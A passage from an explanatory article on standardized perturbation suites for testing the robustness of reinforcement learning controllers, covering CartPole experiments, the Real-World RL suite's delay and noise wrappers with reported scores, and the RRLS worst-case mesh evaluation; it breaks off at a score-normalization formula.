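# Standardized perturbation suites for testing the robustness of reinforcement learning controllers

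## What is a perturbation suite, and why was one wanted?

A perturbation suite is a published set of simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot walk, with disturbances of adjustable strength. A researcher can make the robot's torso heavier or the floor more slippery, add noise to the robot's sensors, or delay its motors. Researchers use the suites to test controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The tests measure robustness, which is how much of its performance a controller keeps when conditions differ from those in training. Because the disturbances come with the tasks, laboratories with rival methods can run the same test.

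### The loop and the score

In reinforcement learning, a controller (also called an agent) repeatedly receives an observation and outputs an action, and the environment returns a reward, which is a single number, along with the next observation. In CartPole, a common beginner's task, the controller has to balance a pole hinged to a cart that slides along a track. In the version in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023), the observation consists of four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The action is a force that pushes the cart left or right. Each step with the pole upright earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts too far, the cart runs out of bounds or 500 steps have passed. The learning algorithm discovers how to balance the pole by trying out pushes and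 shifting the controller toward those that led to more reward.

Mathematically the loop is a Markov decision process, a tuple $(S, A, p, r)$. Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions; $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows when the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$; and $r(s, a)$ is the reward. The word "Markov" stands for an assumption, namely that the present state and action suffice to predict the next state and that earlier history adds nothing. All the physics of the task, its masses, lengths, friction and gravity, sits inside $p$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. A finished controller is a policy, nowadays usually in the form of a neural network. The return is the total reward that the controller collects in one episode, and training searches for the policy with the highest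 expected return,

$$J(\pi, p) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi, p}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode. Many learning algorithms multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, but the scores that researchers report are mostly plain totals.

Most of the harder tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move under forces and contacts. Researchers usually take them from one of two collections, Gymnasium (the successor to OpenAI's Gym) or the DeepMind Control Suite. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) credits such collections with making experiments reproducible and comparable. A typical task is HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner whose controller reads 17 numbers and sets six joint torques. It earns reward for moving forward. By default the physics never changes, so the runner's thigh has the same mass in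 the final test as it had through millions of training steps. This default version of a task is called its nominal environment.

### A longer pole

A high nominal return shows that the controller works under one particular $p$, but it shows little about how the controller performs under any other. CartPole provides a clear example. *Learning a subspace of policies for online adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained a controller with a pole length of 0.5 and then ran it in six altered versions of the task, each with one quantity changed. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, so 200 was a perfect return. The controller scored 200 when the pole was ten times as heavy, when it was a hundred times lighter, and when the pushes were twice as strong.

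Doubling the pole's length reduced the mean return to 54.4, with a standard deviation of 81.6. Returns can only lie between 0 and 200, so that spread is close to the widest possible for such a low mean. A minority of trials must have run nearly to full length while most ended early. The mean return was 67.0 with a pole a tenth of the usual length, and 138.9 with pushes a tenth as strong as usual.

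The three perfect scores show that the controller had learned to balance a pole, but they give no sign of the collapse. Intuition would not have helped much either. A tenfold change in mass sounds worse than a twofold change in length, and a longer pole tips over more slowly, so it is not even obvious that the altered task is harder. The controller's reactions were probably timed for the original pole and did not suit the longer one. The only way to find out whether the controller would still work was to change the physics and test it.

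### Where a perturbation can enter

Lengthening the pole perturbs the dynamics $p$, as does a gust of wind or a shove from outside. Other faults leave the physics unchanged and affect other parts of the control loop. A noisy or failing sensor corrupts the observation, so the policy receives $\tilde{s}_t$ while the cart is in state $s_t$. A worn or badly calibrated motor corrupts the action, so the policy outputs $a_t$ but the cart undergoes $\tilde{a}_t$. Noise can also corrupt the reward, but this matters only while the controller is still learning, because a finished policy doesn't use the reward. Finally, faults can affect timing. With a delay of $\delta$ steps, the push that moves the cart at time $t$ is the one the policy chose at $t - \delta$, in response to an earlier situation.

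Researchers divide up these entry points slightly differently. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) places a "disruptor" at the observation (which here includes the observed reward), the action and the environment, and treats time delays as one cause of faulty observations. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives timing its own category and adds another for semantics, such as changed lighting or a moved goal. Timing merits a separate category because, under a delay, the next state depends on pushes already on their way to the cart. The current state and newest action are then not enough to predict that state, so the Markov assumption fails unless the controller also tracks its recent actions.

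### Worst case and average

Once the environment can vary, "the best policy" needs a new definition. The theory starts from an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, which contains all the versions of the environment against which a controller is meant to be robust. For CartPole it might hold every pole length between 0.5 and 1.0. Robust reinforcement learning then looks for

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, p).$$

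The formula scores each policy by its return in the version of the environment where it does worst, then selects the policy with the highest score. The idea comes from work on robust Markov decision processes by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui in 2005. In that theory, an imaginary opponent called "nature" chooses the physics to hurt the policy and can change them at every step. Most practical tests are milder and keep the physics fixed for a whole episode.

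Domain randomization, the most popular practical alternative, draws the physical parameters at random during training, usually anew for every episode. It aims at the mean instead of the minimum:

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{U}(\mathcal{P})}\left[J(\pi, p)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{P})$ is the uniform distribution over the set. A policy can do well by this measure and still fail badly in some corner of $\mathcal{P}$, provided the corner is small.

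The two objectives can rank the same controllers differently, as in the CartPole experiment. One method tested there learns a range of policies, tries ten of them in the altered environment and keeps the best. Over the six versions, this method averaged 168.1 and the single policy averaged 143.4. But its lowest return was 50.7, with the short pole, while the single policy's lowest was 54.4. The single policy therefore ranks higher on the worst-case score, although that gap is far smaller than the spread between trials and is best read as a tie.

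Optimizing for the worst case can reduce return under nominal conditions. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared several variants of the deep Q-network, a standard learning algorithm, on CartPole. The variant that optimized for the worst case held up when the pole length changed, but it was too cautious at the nominal length and lost return there. A reported worst-case score is the lowest return over the versions of the task that someone actually ran. No test can search a whole uncertainty set, so the true minimum may be lower. Adding versions can also lower the minimum but never raise it, so a worst-case score means very little unless the perturbation range is reported with it.

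### During training or after it

The long pole was introduced only after the CartPole controller had been trained, which makes this a post-training test. In an in-training test, the perturbation is present during both training and testing. Gu and colleagues offer both kinds. They point out that roboticists often add noise during training to prepare a controller for real hardware, while a post-training test simulates the case where the learning algorithm has no advance information about what will vary.

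The two kinds of test measure different things. Suppose a controller trains from the first episode with a pole of length 1.0 and ends up with a return of 200. This shows that the learning algorithm can cope with long poles, but not how a controller trained on short poles would react to a long one. The 54.4 above measures that reaction. When Gu and colleagues added random noise to the observations and actions of HalfCheetah, the returns of standard algorithms fell quickly as the noise grew, and they fell most in the post-training tests. Scores from the two kinds of test are therefore not comparable, even if the task, perturbation and strength all match.

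Only the post-training test strictly fits the usual meaning of robustness, which Zouitine and colleagues tie to maintaining performance without further training. But the term "post-training" doesn't specify how a controller was trained. Chen and colleagues let each algorithm train in its own way, then freeze the resulting policies and test them all under the same perturbations. A controller trained with domain randomization has already practiced on varied physics, while one from a standard algorithm has trained only on the nominal environment. The test is fair in that it is the same for both, but some of the first controller's advantage may come from having trained on conditions like those in the test. Readers need to know the training procedure to judge how much.

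### One-off tests, and a proposal in 2019

By 2019 robust reinforcement learning had many algorithms but no common test. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) worked on nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. For the cart and pole, they gave their robust controller three pole lengths as its uncertainty set and tested it on three others. They picked the values by hand, which they said was common practice and defensible because practitioners often know their systems well. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, published the same year, agents trained at a nominal pole length of 0.75, with an uncertainty set of 15 lengths from a normal distribution around that value.

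Both choices are reasonable, but together they make the two sets of results impossible to compare. Later papers have added more variants of the same small task. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) multiplies the pole's length by a factor and runs episodes of up to 500 steps, so a return of 200 is two fifths of the maximum, whereas it was a perfect score in the 2021 experiment. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) trains on poles 0.35 to 0.75 meters long and tests on poles of up to 1.32 meters. A method's good results in one of these papers therefore don't show whether it would beat the methods in the others.

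A worse problem than mismatched numbers is that, in a one-off test, the people who invent the method also choose the perturbation. They may, without any bad intent, choose a kind that the method handles well. Gu and colleagues warn that such environments "can be narrow or over-fitted to the proposed algorithms". A test that someone else fixed in advance removes much of the freedom to choose a favorable perturbation.

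Researchers who wanted to use reinforcement learning on real machines led the push for a shared test. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, a position paper from Google Brain and DeepMind, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) attributed the technique's slow spread beyond simulation, where it had achieved superhuman results, to nine challenges that research simulators mostly leave out. Several concern learning itself, such as having little data or only the logs of an older controller, and others concern safety limits and the need to explain decisions to operators. Two lead directly to perturbations. One is that real systems have delays in their sensors, motors and rewards. The other is that real systems are noisy, change with wear, and have parts that are hidden from the controller. For example, a pump loses efficiency, or each robot on a production line behaves a little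 differently from the next.

For each challenge, the three authors proposed a way to measure progress. For robustness, they gave both the worst-case objective and a simple average over $K$ perturbed test environments. They argued for looking beyond the average because a factory needs an algorithm that works on every one of its robots. As an example, they sketched a harder version of the Control Suite's humanoid task. Each evaluation episode would draw new friction, masses and centers of gravity, and a queue would delay the controller's actions by $n$ steps. An appendix added ideas for other tasks, including a cart whose track friction grows with time and a walker with a leg motor that occasionally fails to respond.

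Dulac-Arnold and two colleagues left the designers of each experiment to decide which perturbations mattered, and their paper did not supply a set of fixed values. They called the possibilities "effectively endless" and cautioned that some choices could make a task impossible to learn. They planned an open-source benchmark as future work, at that point mainly for the safety constraints. The next year, all three joined four colleagues in releasing a benchmark with a wider scope, the Real-World RL suite. It extends the DeepMind Control Suite and is described in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020).

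## What does the Real-World RL suite do to a control task, and how did agents fare?

The Real-World RL suite keeps the rules of each DeepMind Control Suite task but places a software wrapper between the task and the controller. The wrapper can delay or distort observations, actions and rewards, and it can change the physics before an episode starts. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues supplied seven wrappers for eight tasks: swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, walking and running with a two-legged walker, walking and running with a four-legged robot, and standing and walking with a humanoid. Each wrapper's strength can be set anywhere from having no effect to making the task impossible to solve. The code also contains a manipulator arm, which the software's guide, Google Research's *Real-World Reinforcement Learning (RWRL) Challenge Framework* (2020), describes as "less tested".

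A user chooses the perturbations in the line of code that loads the task. *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges* (Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold, 2020) gives the example of a researcher who delays every action by 20 steps by adding one argument to that line, without changing the rest of the experiment. Users can combine perturbations in any mixture by adding more arguments.

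### How each perturbation works

Delays use a buffer, in effect a queue. Each new action joins the back, and the robot carries out the one at the front. Observations can wait in a queue of their own, and the two delays add up. If $d_a$ is the action delay and $d_o$ the observation delay, the action that the robot carries out at time $t$ is

$$\tilde{a}_t = \pi(s_{t - d_a - d_o}),$$

so two delays of three steps leave the robot responding to the situation of six steps ago. The wrapper can also hold back rewards.

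Action repetition simulates a controller that computes too slowly. With a repetition of $k$, the controller chooses an action every $k$ steps and the robot repeats it on the steps between. A repetition of 1 means no perturbation.

The noise wrapper adds normally distributed noise to every observation or action, and the user sets the standard deviation. Control Suite actions lie between −1 and 1, so a standard deviation of 1.0 is as large as the strongest command the controller can give. The wrapper also simulates stuck sensors, which repeat their last value for a set number of steps, and dropped sensors, which send zero. Each sensor fails independently with a set probability, and the user can make motors fail in the same two ways.

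Another wrapper draws fresh, meaningless numbers from a normal distribution and appends them to the observation, so the controller has to learn which inputs to ignore.

The last kind of perturbation changes the robot's body or its surroundings. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues made 15 quantities adjustable across the four robots, including the length of the pole, the length of the walker's thigh, the friction of the ground and the size of the humanoid's head. A schedule sets how the chosen quantity changes between episodes. Under the uniform schedule, the wrapper draws a new value from a fixed range, so training an ordinary algorithm this way amounts to domain randomization. Under the cyclic schedule, the value rises by random amounts until it reaches the top of the range, then returns to the bottom, like a part that wears out and is replaced. Other schedules include a random walk and a constant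 value.

Some of the suite has little to do with robustness. One wrapper reports at every step whether the robot has broken a safety constraint, such as a limit on the cart's acceleration, and another includes such constraints in the reward. The suite also has logs for offline learning, in which an algorithm trains on recorded episodes without interacting with the task. TensorFlow's dataset catalog lists 40 of these datasets on eight tasks, some recorded without perturbations and some at the Easy level described below.

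### Two algorithms, one perturbation at a time

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues ran D4PG and DMPO, both among the strongest algorithms on the unperturbed Control Suite at the time. D4PG trains two neural networks: an actor, which picks the action, and a critic, which predicts the return that will follow. Training shifts the actor toward actions with higher predicted returns. DMPO also has a critic, but its policy assigns probabilities to actions instead of picking a single one. It samples several actions in each state, weights them by the critic's predictions and trains the policy to favor the better ones. The team left out SAC and PPO, two other standard algorithms, because it judged that the extra insight would not justify the environmental impact of thousands more runs.

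The experiments used four of the eight tasks: swinging up the pole (one motor command per step) and walking with the two-legged walker (six), the quadruped (12) and the humanoid (21). Each algorithm trained for 30,000 episodes, and the team repeated every run with five random seeds. The score is the mean return over the last 100 episodes, out of a possible 1,000. The team tuned both algorithms on the nominal environment and kept those settings throughout.

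Delaying actions and delaying observations did similar damage, with returns falling steadily as either delay grew toward 20 steps. Delaying rewards did much less. On most tasks, returns did not drop noticeably until the delay reached about 100 steps, although they dropped sooner on the humanoid. The meaningless inputs did almost no harm. Both algorithms still reached their best returns on the pole, the walker and the quadruped, though they took somewhat longer on the walker.

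When faults were rare and short, dropped sensors did more damage than stuck ones. Neither gives the controller new information, but a stuck sensor's reading from a moment ago is usually close to the truth, while a dropped sensor's zero may be far from it. The quadruped coped better with repeated actions than the pole and the walker did, although it has more joints and sensors. The team attributes this to its four legs, which make it the most stable of the robots, so it stumbles when it repeats a stale command that would likely make a humanoid fall.

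### The Easy, Medium and Hard levels

Real machines usually have more than one problem at once, so the suite includes combined perturbations at three severity levels, each of which a user can load with a single word. The levels turn on almost everything described above except the safety constraints and the mixed rewards.

| Perturbation | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action delay (steps) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
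| Observation delay (steps) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Reward delay (steps) | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Action repetition | 1 (none) | 2 | 3 |
| Noise on actions and on observations (standard deviation) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Stuck sensors (probability, duration) | 1%, 1 step | 5%, 5 steps | 10%, 10 steps |
| Dropped sensors (probability, duration) | 1%, 1 step | 5%, 5 steps | 10%, 10 steps |
| Meaningless inputs | 10 | 20 | 50 |

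One physical quantity per robot also varies, over a range that widens from level to level.

The sensor settings are harsher than they look, because longer faults cover more of the episode. If a working sensor fails with probability $p$ at each step and stays faulty for $m$ steps, it is faulty for a fraction $pm/(pm + 1 - p)$ of the time. This fraction is 1% at the Easy level, 21% at Medium and 53% at Hard. Since sticking and dropping both occur, only about 22% of readings at the Hard level are free of both faults, and those are still noisy.

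The table below gives the mean returns that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues reported, with the share of the nominal return that each algorithm kept.

| Task | Algorithm | Nominal | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole swing-up | D4PG | 860 | 482 (56%) | 175 (20%) | 108 (13%) |
| Pole swing-up | DMPO | 859 | 464 (54%) | 156 (18%) | 138 (16%) |
| Walker | D4PG | 983 | 514 (52%) | 75 (8%) | 60 (6%) |
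| Walker | DMPO | 978 | 474 (49%) | 65 (7%) | 63 (6%) |
| Quadruped | D4PG | 999 | 788 (79%) | 268 (27%) | 281 (28%) |
| Quadruped | DMPO | 998 | 568 (57%) | 180 (18%) | 145 (14%) |
| Humanoid | D4PG | 934 | 103 (11%) | 1.3 (0.1%) | 1.3 (0.1%) |
| Humanoid | DMPO | 788 | 1.3 (0.2%) | 1.3 (0.2%) | 1.4 (0.2%) |

Averaged over the four tasks, D4PG kept 50% of its nominal return at the Easy level, 14% at Medium and 12% at Hard. On the quadruped task, D4PG scored 13 points higher at Hard than at Medium, but that difference is too small to be meaningful given standard deviations of 123 and 136. Both algorithms had probably lost most of the return they could lose by the Medium level, so for these two, the Hard level can hardly distinguish a poor controller from a slightly better one.

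D4PG beat DMPO on all four tasks at the Easy level. It also lost less return than DMPO while learning all four unperturbed tasks, so its lead may reflect faster learning rather than greater robustness.

### Learning with faults and surviving them

Almost all of these scores come from in-training tests. The team chose this design because a real machine has no separate training environment to practice in. The humanoid's return of 1.3 therefore shows that D4PG never learned to walk under Medium conditions. It doesn't show that a humanoid that already walked well would fall over when the faults began. Such a humanoid might do better, since it would have learned its gait from clean readings, or just as badly, since it would never have experienced a delay. The reward delay, part of every level, could not affect it.

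In one experiment, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained D4PG on the nominal version of each task, stopped the learning and then varied the adjustable physical quantities. Returns changed with the physics, and in many cases the policy failed completely. Policies for walking robots failed in the same way as the CartPole controller did with a longer pole, so the problem is not limited to a beginner's task. The team also used this sweep to decide which quantities to vary during training.

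The sweep is a proper but narrow post-training test. It covers one algorithm and varies only physical quantities, so it doesn't show how a finished policy handles delays, noise or broken sensors. It also includes no algorithm designed for robustness, so it is unclear how much of the failure was avoidable. The software allows wider tests, since a researcher can switch on any wrapper after training.

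### Why mild perturbations do so much harm together

The team based the Easy settings on its experiments with single perturbations, choosing values at which the algorithms still came close to their best returns. Combining them produced what the paper calls a "surprisingly difficult task". The difficulty is less surprising if losses too small to notice individually compound. Nine perturbations are active at the Easy level, since a repetition of 1 has no effect. If each one reduced the return by 7% and the losses multiplied, the controller would keep $0.93^9$, or about 52%, which is what D4PG kept on the walker.

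The same calculation doesn't work for the humanoid. To leave D4PG with 11%, each perturbation would have to reduce the agent's return by about 22%, which is too much to count as close to the best return. Either some of the Easy settings were not mild for the humanoid, or the perturbations made one another worse. The published scores cover single perturbations and the complete set, not partial combinations, so they don't show which. But there are good reasons to expect the perturbations to interact.

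Combining perturbations makes the robot respond later, because the observation delay and the action delay add up. In the experiments on single perturbations, a three-step delay made the robot respond three steps late. With combined perturbations, it responds six steps late at the Easy level, 12 at Medium and 18 at Hard, and repetition can add one or two more. Lag is particularly harmful for an unstable robot. If a lean grows by 5% with every uncorrected step, it grows by a factor of 1.34 after six steps and 2.41 after 18. Any error in the controller's reading of the lean grows with it, so the same sensor noise does more harm when the lag is longer.

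A controller can compensate for a lag by predicting where the robot will be when the action takes effect. This requires its own recent actions and a good estimate of the robot's motion. Noise, stuck sensors and dropped sensors all make that estimate worse. Averaging several readings is the usual remedy for noise, but a delay makes those readings even older. Varying physics also makes prediction harder, because the prediction depends on properties such as the pole's length, which the controller can't observe and would have to infer from how the pole has been moving.

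All of these remedies require memory, which D4PG and DMPO lacked because their networks received only the latest observation. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention two common ways to supply past information: feeding in several recent observations at once, or using a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step. They describe their own agents as naive learners not designed for these conditions. A controller without memory can often cope with one mild perturbation, but with nine it lacks most of the information it would need to tell a broken sensor from a real stumble.

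Under the same settings, robots with more sensors also receive faulty data more often. At the Easy level, about 2% of readings are stuck or dropped at any moment. The pole task has five readings, so at least one is faulty in about 10% of steps. The humanoid has 67, so at least one is faulty in about 74% of steps. The humanoid is also the least stable of the four robots.

The perturbations hinder learning as well as control. A humanoid that falls moments into every episode collects almost no examples of walking to learn from. Noise alters its few good actions before they reach the motors, and the rewards for those actions arrive ten steps later, when the robot may already be on the ground. This may be why the humanoid's returns drop almost to zero, while the quadruped's decline gradually.

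### Later scores on the same levels

These results are from 2020, and other algorithms soon did better. *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced STAC, which adjusts many of its own settings while it learns, such as how heavily it discounts later rewards. A variant called STACX adds auxiliary learning tasks. Both beat D4PG and DMPO on average over the combined levels, and STAC came close to a perfect score on the pole and the quadruped at the Easy level. Self-tuning helps learning in general and is not specific to delays or faulty sensors, so the higher scores fit the view that the levels measure the ability to learn under difficult conditions.

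*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) reported a larger improvement. Its algorithm, Sampled MuZero, learns a model of the task and plans with it. Before every move, it samples 20 possible actions and runs 50 simulations in the model to see where they lead. For the Real-World RL suite, the team added a recurrent network and trained it on stretches of about 32 steps, which is longer than the lag at any of the three levels.

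| Task | Level | D4PG | STACX | Sampled MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole swing-up | Easy | 482 | 734 | 861 |
| Pole swing-up | Medium | 175 | 399 | 517 |
| Pole swing-up | Hard | 108 | 135 | 245 |
| Walker | Easy | 514 | 488 | 960 |
| Walker | Medium | 75 | 94 | 449 |
| Walker | Hard | 60 | 58 | 71 |
| Quadruped | Easy | 788 | 866 | 987 |
| Quadruped | Medium | 268 | 466 | 946 |
| Quadruped | Hard | 281 | 352 | 348 |
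| Humanoid | Easy | 103 | 1.2 | 289 |
| Humanoid | Medium | 1.3 | 1.2 | 109 |
| Humanoid | Hard | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Over all 12 rows, the mean return is 238 for D4PG, 300 for STACX and 482 for Sampled MuZero. At the Easy level, Sampled MuZero practically solved three of the four tasks. It matched D4PG's unperturbed return on the pole, at 861, and came within 3% of D4PG's unperturbed returns on the walker and the quadruped. Its return on the quadruped fell little even at Medium. Much of the harm in the 2020 results was therefore avoidable, and later results showed within about a year that D4PG's 14% at the Medium level did not hold for reinforcement learning in general.

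The cause of the gain is less clear. It is consistent with the older algorithms having failed for lack of memory, but Sampled MuZero also plans ahead and uses a much larger network, and Hubert and colleagues did not run it on these levels without its memory. They also compared it with the D4PG and DMPO scores published in 2020 instead of retraining those algorithms under their own conditions, and they used three seeds where the original experiments used five. Training a version of D4PG with a recurrent network on the same levels would be an easy test and would help show whether memory made the difference.

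Hubert and colleagues write that their algorithm significantly outperformed the others at all three levels. At Hard, the scores support this only for the pole. Its walker score of 71 is within the spread of the DMPO runs, its quadruped score is level with STACX's, and all the algorithms score between 1.2 and 1.4 on the humanoid. These scores date from April 2021 and appear to be the latest for the complete set of levels, so it is unknown how newer algorithms would do. In 2019, Dulac-Arnold and two colleagues cautioned that some perturbations could make a task impossible to learn, and no published score yet rules that out for the humanoid at Hard.

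## How does the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite measure worst-case performance?

Zouitine and colleagues built the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS) around one measurement, the lowest return that a policy gets when friction and the masses of a robot's parts can vary within fixed limits. RRLS tests finished controllers, while the published levels of the Real-World RL suite mostly test how well an algorithm learns under perturbations. RRLS changes only the physics and has no delays, sensor noise or severity levels. According to SuReLI, the research team that publishes the code, the work belongs to a project on controllers for airships that carry heavy loads. An airship's mass changes with its cargo, so the choice of perturbation is natural.

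### Six tasks and 49 adjustable quantities

RRLS uses six MuJoCo tasks from Gymnasium. Four reward forward movement: Ant (a robot with four legs), HalfCheetah and Walker (two legs each), and Hopper (one leg). HumanoidStandup rewards a humanoid for getting up from the ground, and InvertedPendulum has a pole on a cart. The suite extends the usual Gymnasium commands with `get_params`, which reads the physical parameters, and `set_params`, which overwrites them. A user can set new values when an episode begins or partway through it.

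Users can adjust 49 quantities across the six RRLS tasks, of which three are friction coefficients and 46 are masses of body parts. They can't adjust lengths, so they can't use RRLS to repeat the CartPole experiment in which a longer pole made a good controller fail.

Each task comes with uncertainty sets of one, two and three parameters, except InvertedPendulum, which has only two adjustable quantities and therefore only two sets. Walker's smallest set varies only the friction, from 0.1 to 4.0 around a default of 0.7. The next adds torso mass (0.1 to 5.0, default 3.53), and the largest adds thigh mass (0.1 to 6.0, default 3.93). Zouitine and colleagues based these ranges on the experiments in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022).

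Another family of sets consists of external forces. It goes back to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), in which Pinto, Davidson and colleagues thought it infeasible to list every way a simulator may differ from reality. They pointed out that many of the differences act like extra forces. High friction, for example, acts like a force at the contact points that opposes motion. In RRLS, each force component can range from −3 to 3. Hopper's set has two components, both at the foot, while Ant's has six, spread over the torso and the two front legs.

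### Wrappers for training

RRLS also supplies wrappers for training robust controllers. The domain randomization wrapper draws physical parameters uniformly unless the user supplies another rule. The adversarial wrapper adds a second agent that sets these parameters and can change them at every step. This agent learns to lower the controller's return.

A further wrapper gives the adversary the same motor commands as the controller and blends the two. If the controller outputs $a$ and the adversary outputs $\bar{a}$, the robot carries out

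$$\tilde{a} = \alpha a + (1 - \alpha)\bar{a}.$$

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) introduced this blend as $(1 - \alpha)a + \alpha\bar{a}$. RRLS swaps the weights, so $\alpha$ is easy to misread. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary supplies a tenth of the command in the paper's version and nine tenths in RRLS. The wrapper's name, `ProbabilisticActionRobust`, is also confusing, because the paper uses "probabilistic" for a different scheme, in which the adversary takes over completely with probability $\alpha$.

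### A mesh over the uncertainty set

After training, a function covers the uncertainty set with a uniform grid, by default with ten values for each parameter, and creates one environment for every combination. One parameter therefore gives 10 environments, two give 100 and three give 1,000. The frozen policy runs for several episodes in each environment, and the physics stay constant within an episode.

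Let $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_K$ be the combinations on the mesh, and let $R_i(\pi, \psi_k)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ in the $i$-th of $n$ episodes under $\psi_k$. The mean return at one point of the mesh is

$$\bar{R}(\pi, \psi_k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i(\pi, \psi_k),$$

and the two scores are

$$\text{worst case} = \min_{k} \bar{R}(\pi, \psi_k), \qquad \text{average case} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{R}(\pi, \psi_k).$$

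Tanabe and colleagues had used the same protocol with 30 episodes per point, while Zouitine and colleagues ran five. Even at five, a three-parameter mesh requires 5,000 episodes for each policy. With up to 1,000 steps per episode, evaluating a policy can take 5 million steps, as many as training it.

The suite averages five episodes at each point of the physics mesh and takes the lowest average as the worst-case score. If a walker falls in one of the five episodes at some point, its mean there is somewhat lower, but the score doesn't reveal the fall. Means of five episodes are also noisy, and the lowest of 1,000 noisy means tends to lie below the true minimum on the mesh, which makes policies look worse than they are. Gaps in the mesh make them look better.

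### What a mesh can miss

Tanabe and colleagues trained an InvertedPendulum policy with domain randomization on pole masses from 1 to 31. It did well over most of the range but poorly with the lightest poles, so its average-case score was 932 and its worst-case score only 318. This weakness showed up in the worst-case score because at least one of the mesh's ten points, which were about three units apart, fell within the range of failures. A narrower range could have fallen between two points and been missed. In a three-parameter set, a region of failure can fill roughly a thousandth of the volume without containing a mesh point.

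Another weakness is that the mesh may miss the upper edges of the parameter ranges. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) introduced IWOCS, a training method that repeatedly searches for the physics in which the current policy does worst and trains another policy there. For HumanoidStandup with two varying masses, all ten runs found the same first worst case, with masses of 7.21 and 14.41. The ranges end at 8.0 and 16.0, so both masses lie exactly a tenth of the range below the upper limit. The mesh apparently stopped one step short of the limits, and the worst case was its outermost corner. The uncertainty set also included heavier robots, which could well have scored lower. SuReLI's guide describes dividing each range into ten segments, which leaves open whether the meshes in RRLS include the upper limits.

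A mesh over many parameters contains too many environments to test. Ant has 13 adjustable masses, and ten values for each would make ten trillion environments. The default sets therefore vary at most three parameters and leave the rest at their default values. A search that concentrates on regions where the policy performs badly could cover more parameters. One version of IWOCS replaces the mesh with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that samples candidate settings and moves toward those with the lowest returns. This version produced policies almost as robust as those from the mesh search, but the final scores still came from a mesh. Nobody appears to have used such a search for the official RRLS test.

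Finally, the mesh keeps physical parameters fixed within each episode. In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) study parameters that drift by at most a fixed amount per step. Their example is a pendulum whose rod loses mass or stretches with wear. A policy could do well at every point of the mesh and still do poorly when a mass changes during an episode. The adversarial wrapper can produce such changes, but the mesh scores don't measure performance under them.

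### The five methods

Zouitine and colleagues compared five ways to train a controller. The baseline was TD3, a standard algorithm with an actor and two critics, trained only on the nominal environment. TD3 uses the lower of the two critics' predictions to avoid overestimating returns. Domain randomization was TD3 with new physics in every episode.

RARL, from Pinto and colleagues, trains a controller and an adversary in turns, holding each fixed while the other learns. The original adversary pushes the robot at chosen points. Taking turns can make training unstable, as Tanabe and colleagues showed with a small example. Suppose the controller chooses $x$ to maximize $y^2 - x^2 + \alpha xy$ and the adversary chooses $y$ to minimize it. The best replies are $x = (\alpha/2)y$ and $y = -(\alpha/2)x$, so every full round multiplies $x$ by $-\alpha^2/4$. If $\alpha$ is greater than 2, both numbers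 grow in size without limit, even though the solution is $x = y = 0$. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reviews later studies that found RARL can be unstable even on problems with linear physics and quadratic costs.

NR-MDP, from Tessler and colleagues, trains the controller while an adversary alters its motor commands through the blend described above. This training is also meant to prepare the controller for changed physics, since a heavier robot behaves much as if something were pushing against its movements.

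M2TD3, from Tanabe and colleagues, gives the critic the physical parameters as an extra input so it can predict the return under any physics in the set. The algorithm keeps five candidates for the worst physics. At each update, it takes the candidate with the lowest predicted return and adjusts it slightly to lower that return further, while changing the policy to raise it. It replaces candidates that come too close to one another or are rarely the worst. Keeping several candidates seems to help. On InvertedPendulum, the worst-case score was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten.

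### Scores in the worst case

The comparison used the three-parameter sets of every task except InvertedPendulum, which has none. Each method trained for 5 million steps with ten random seeds. All five methods used TD3 as their base algorithm, with networks of the same size.

Returns on HumanoidStandup are in the tens of thousands and those on Hopper in the hundreds, so Zouitine and colleagues rescaled them. If $v$ is a method's score on a task, its normalized score is

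$$\frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{\left|v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}}\right|}.$$

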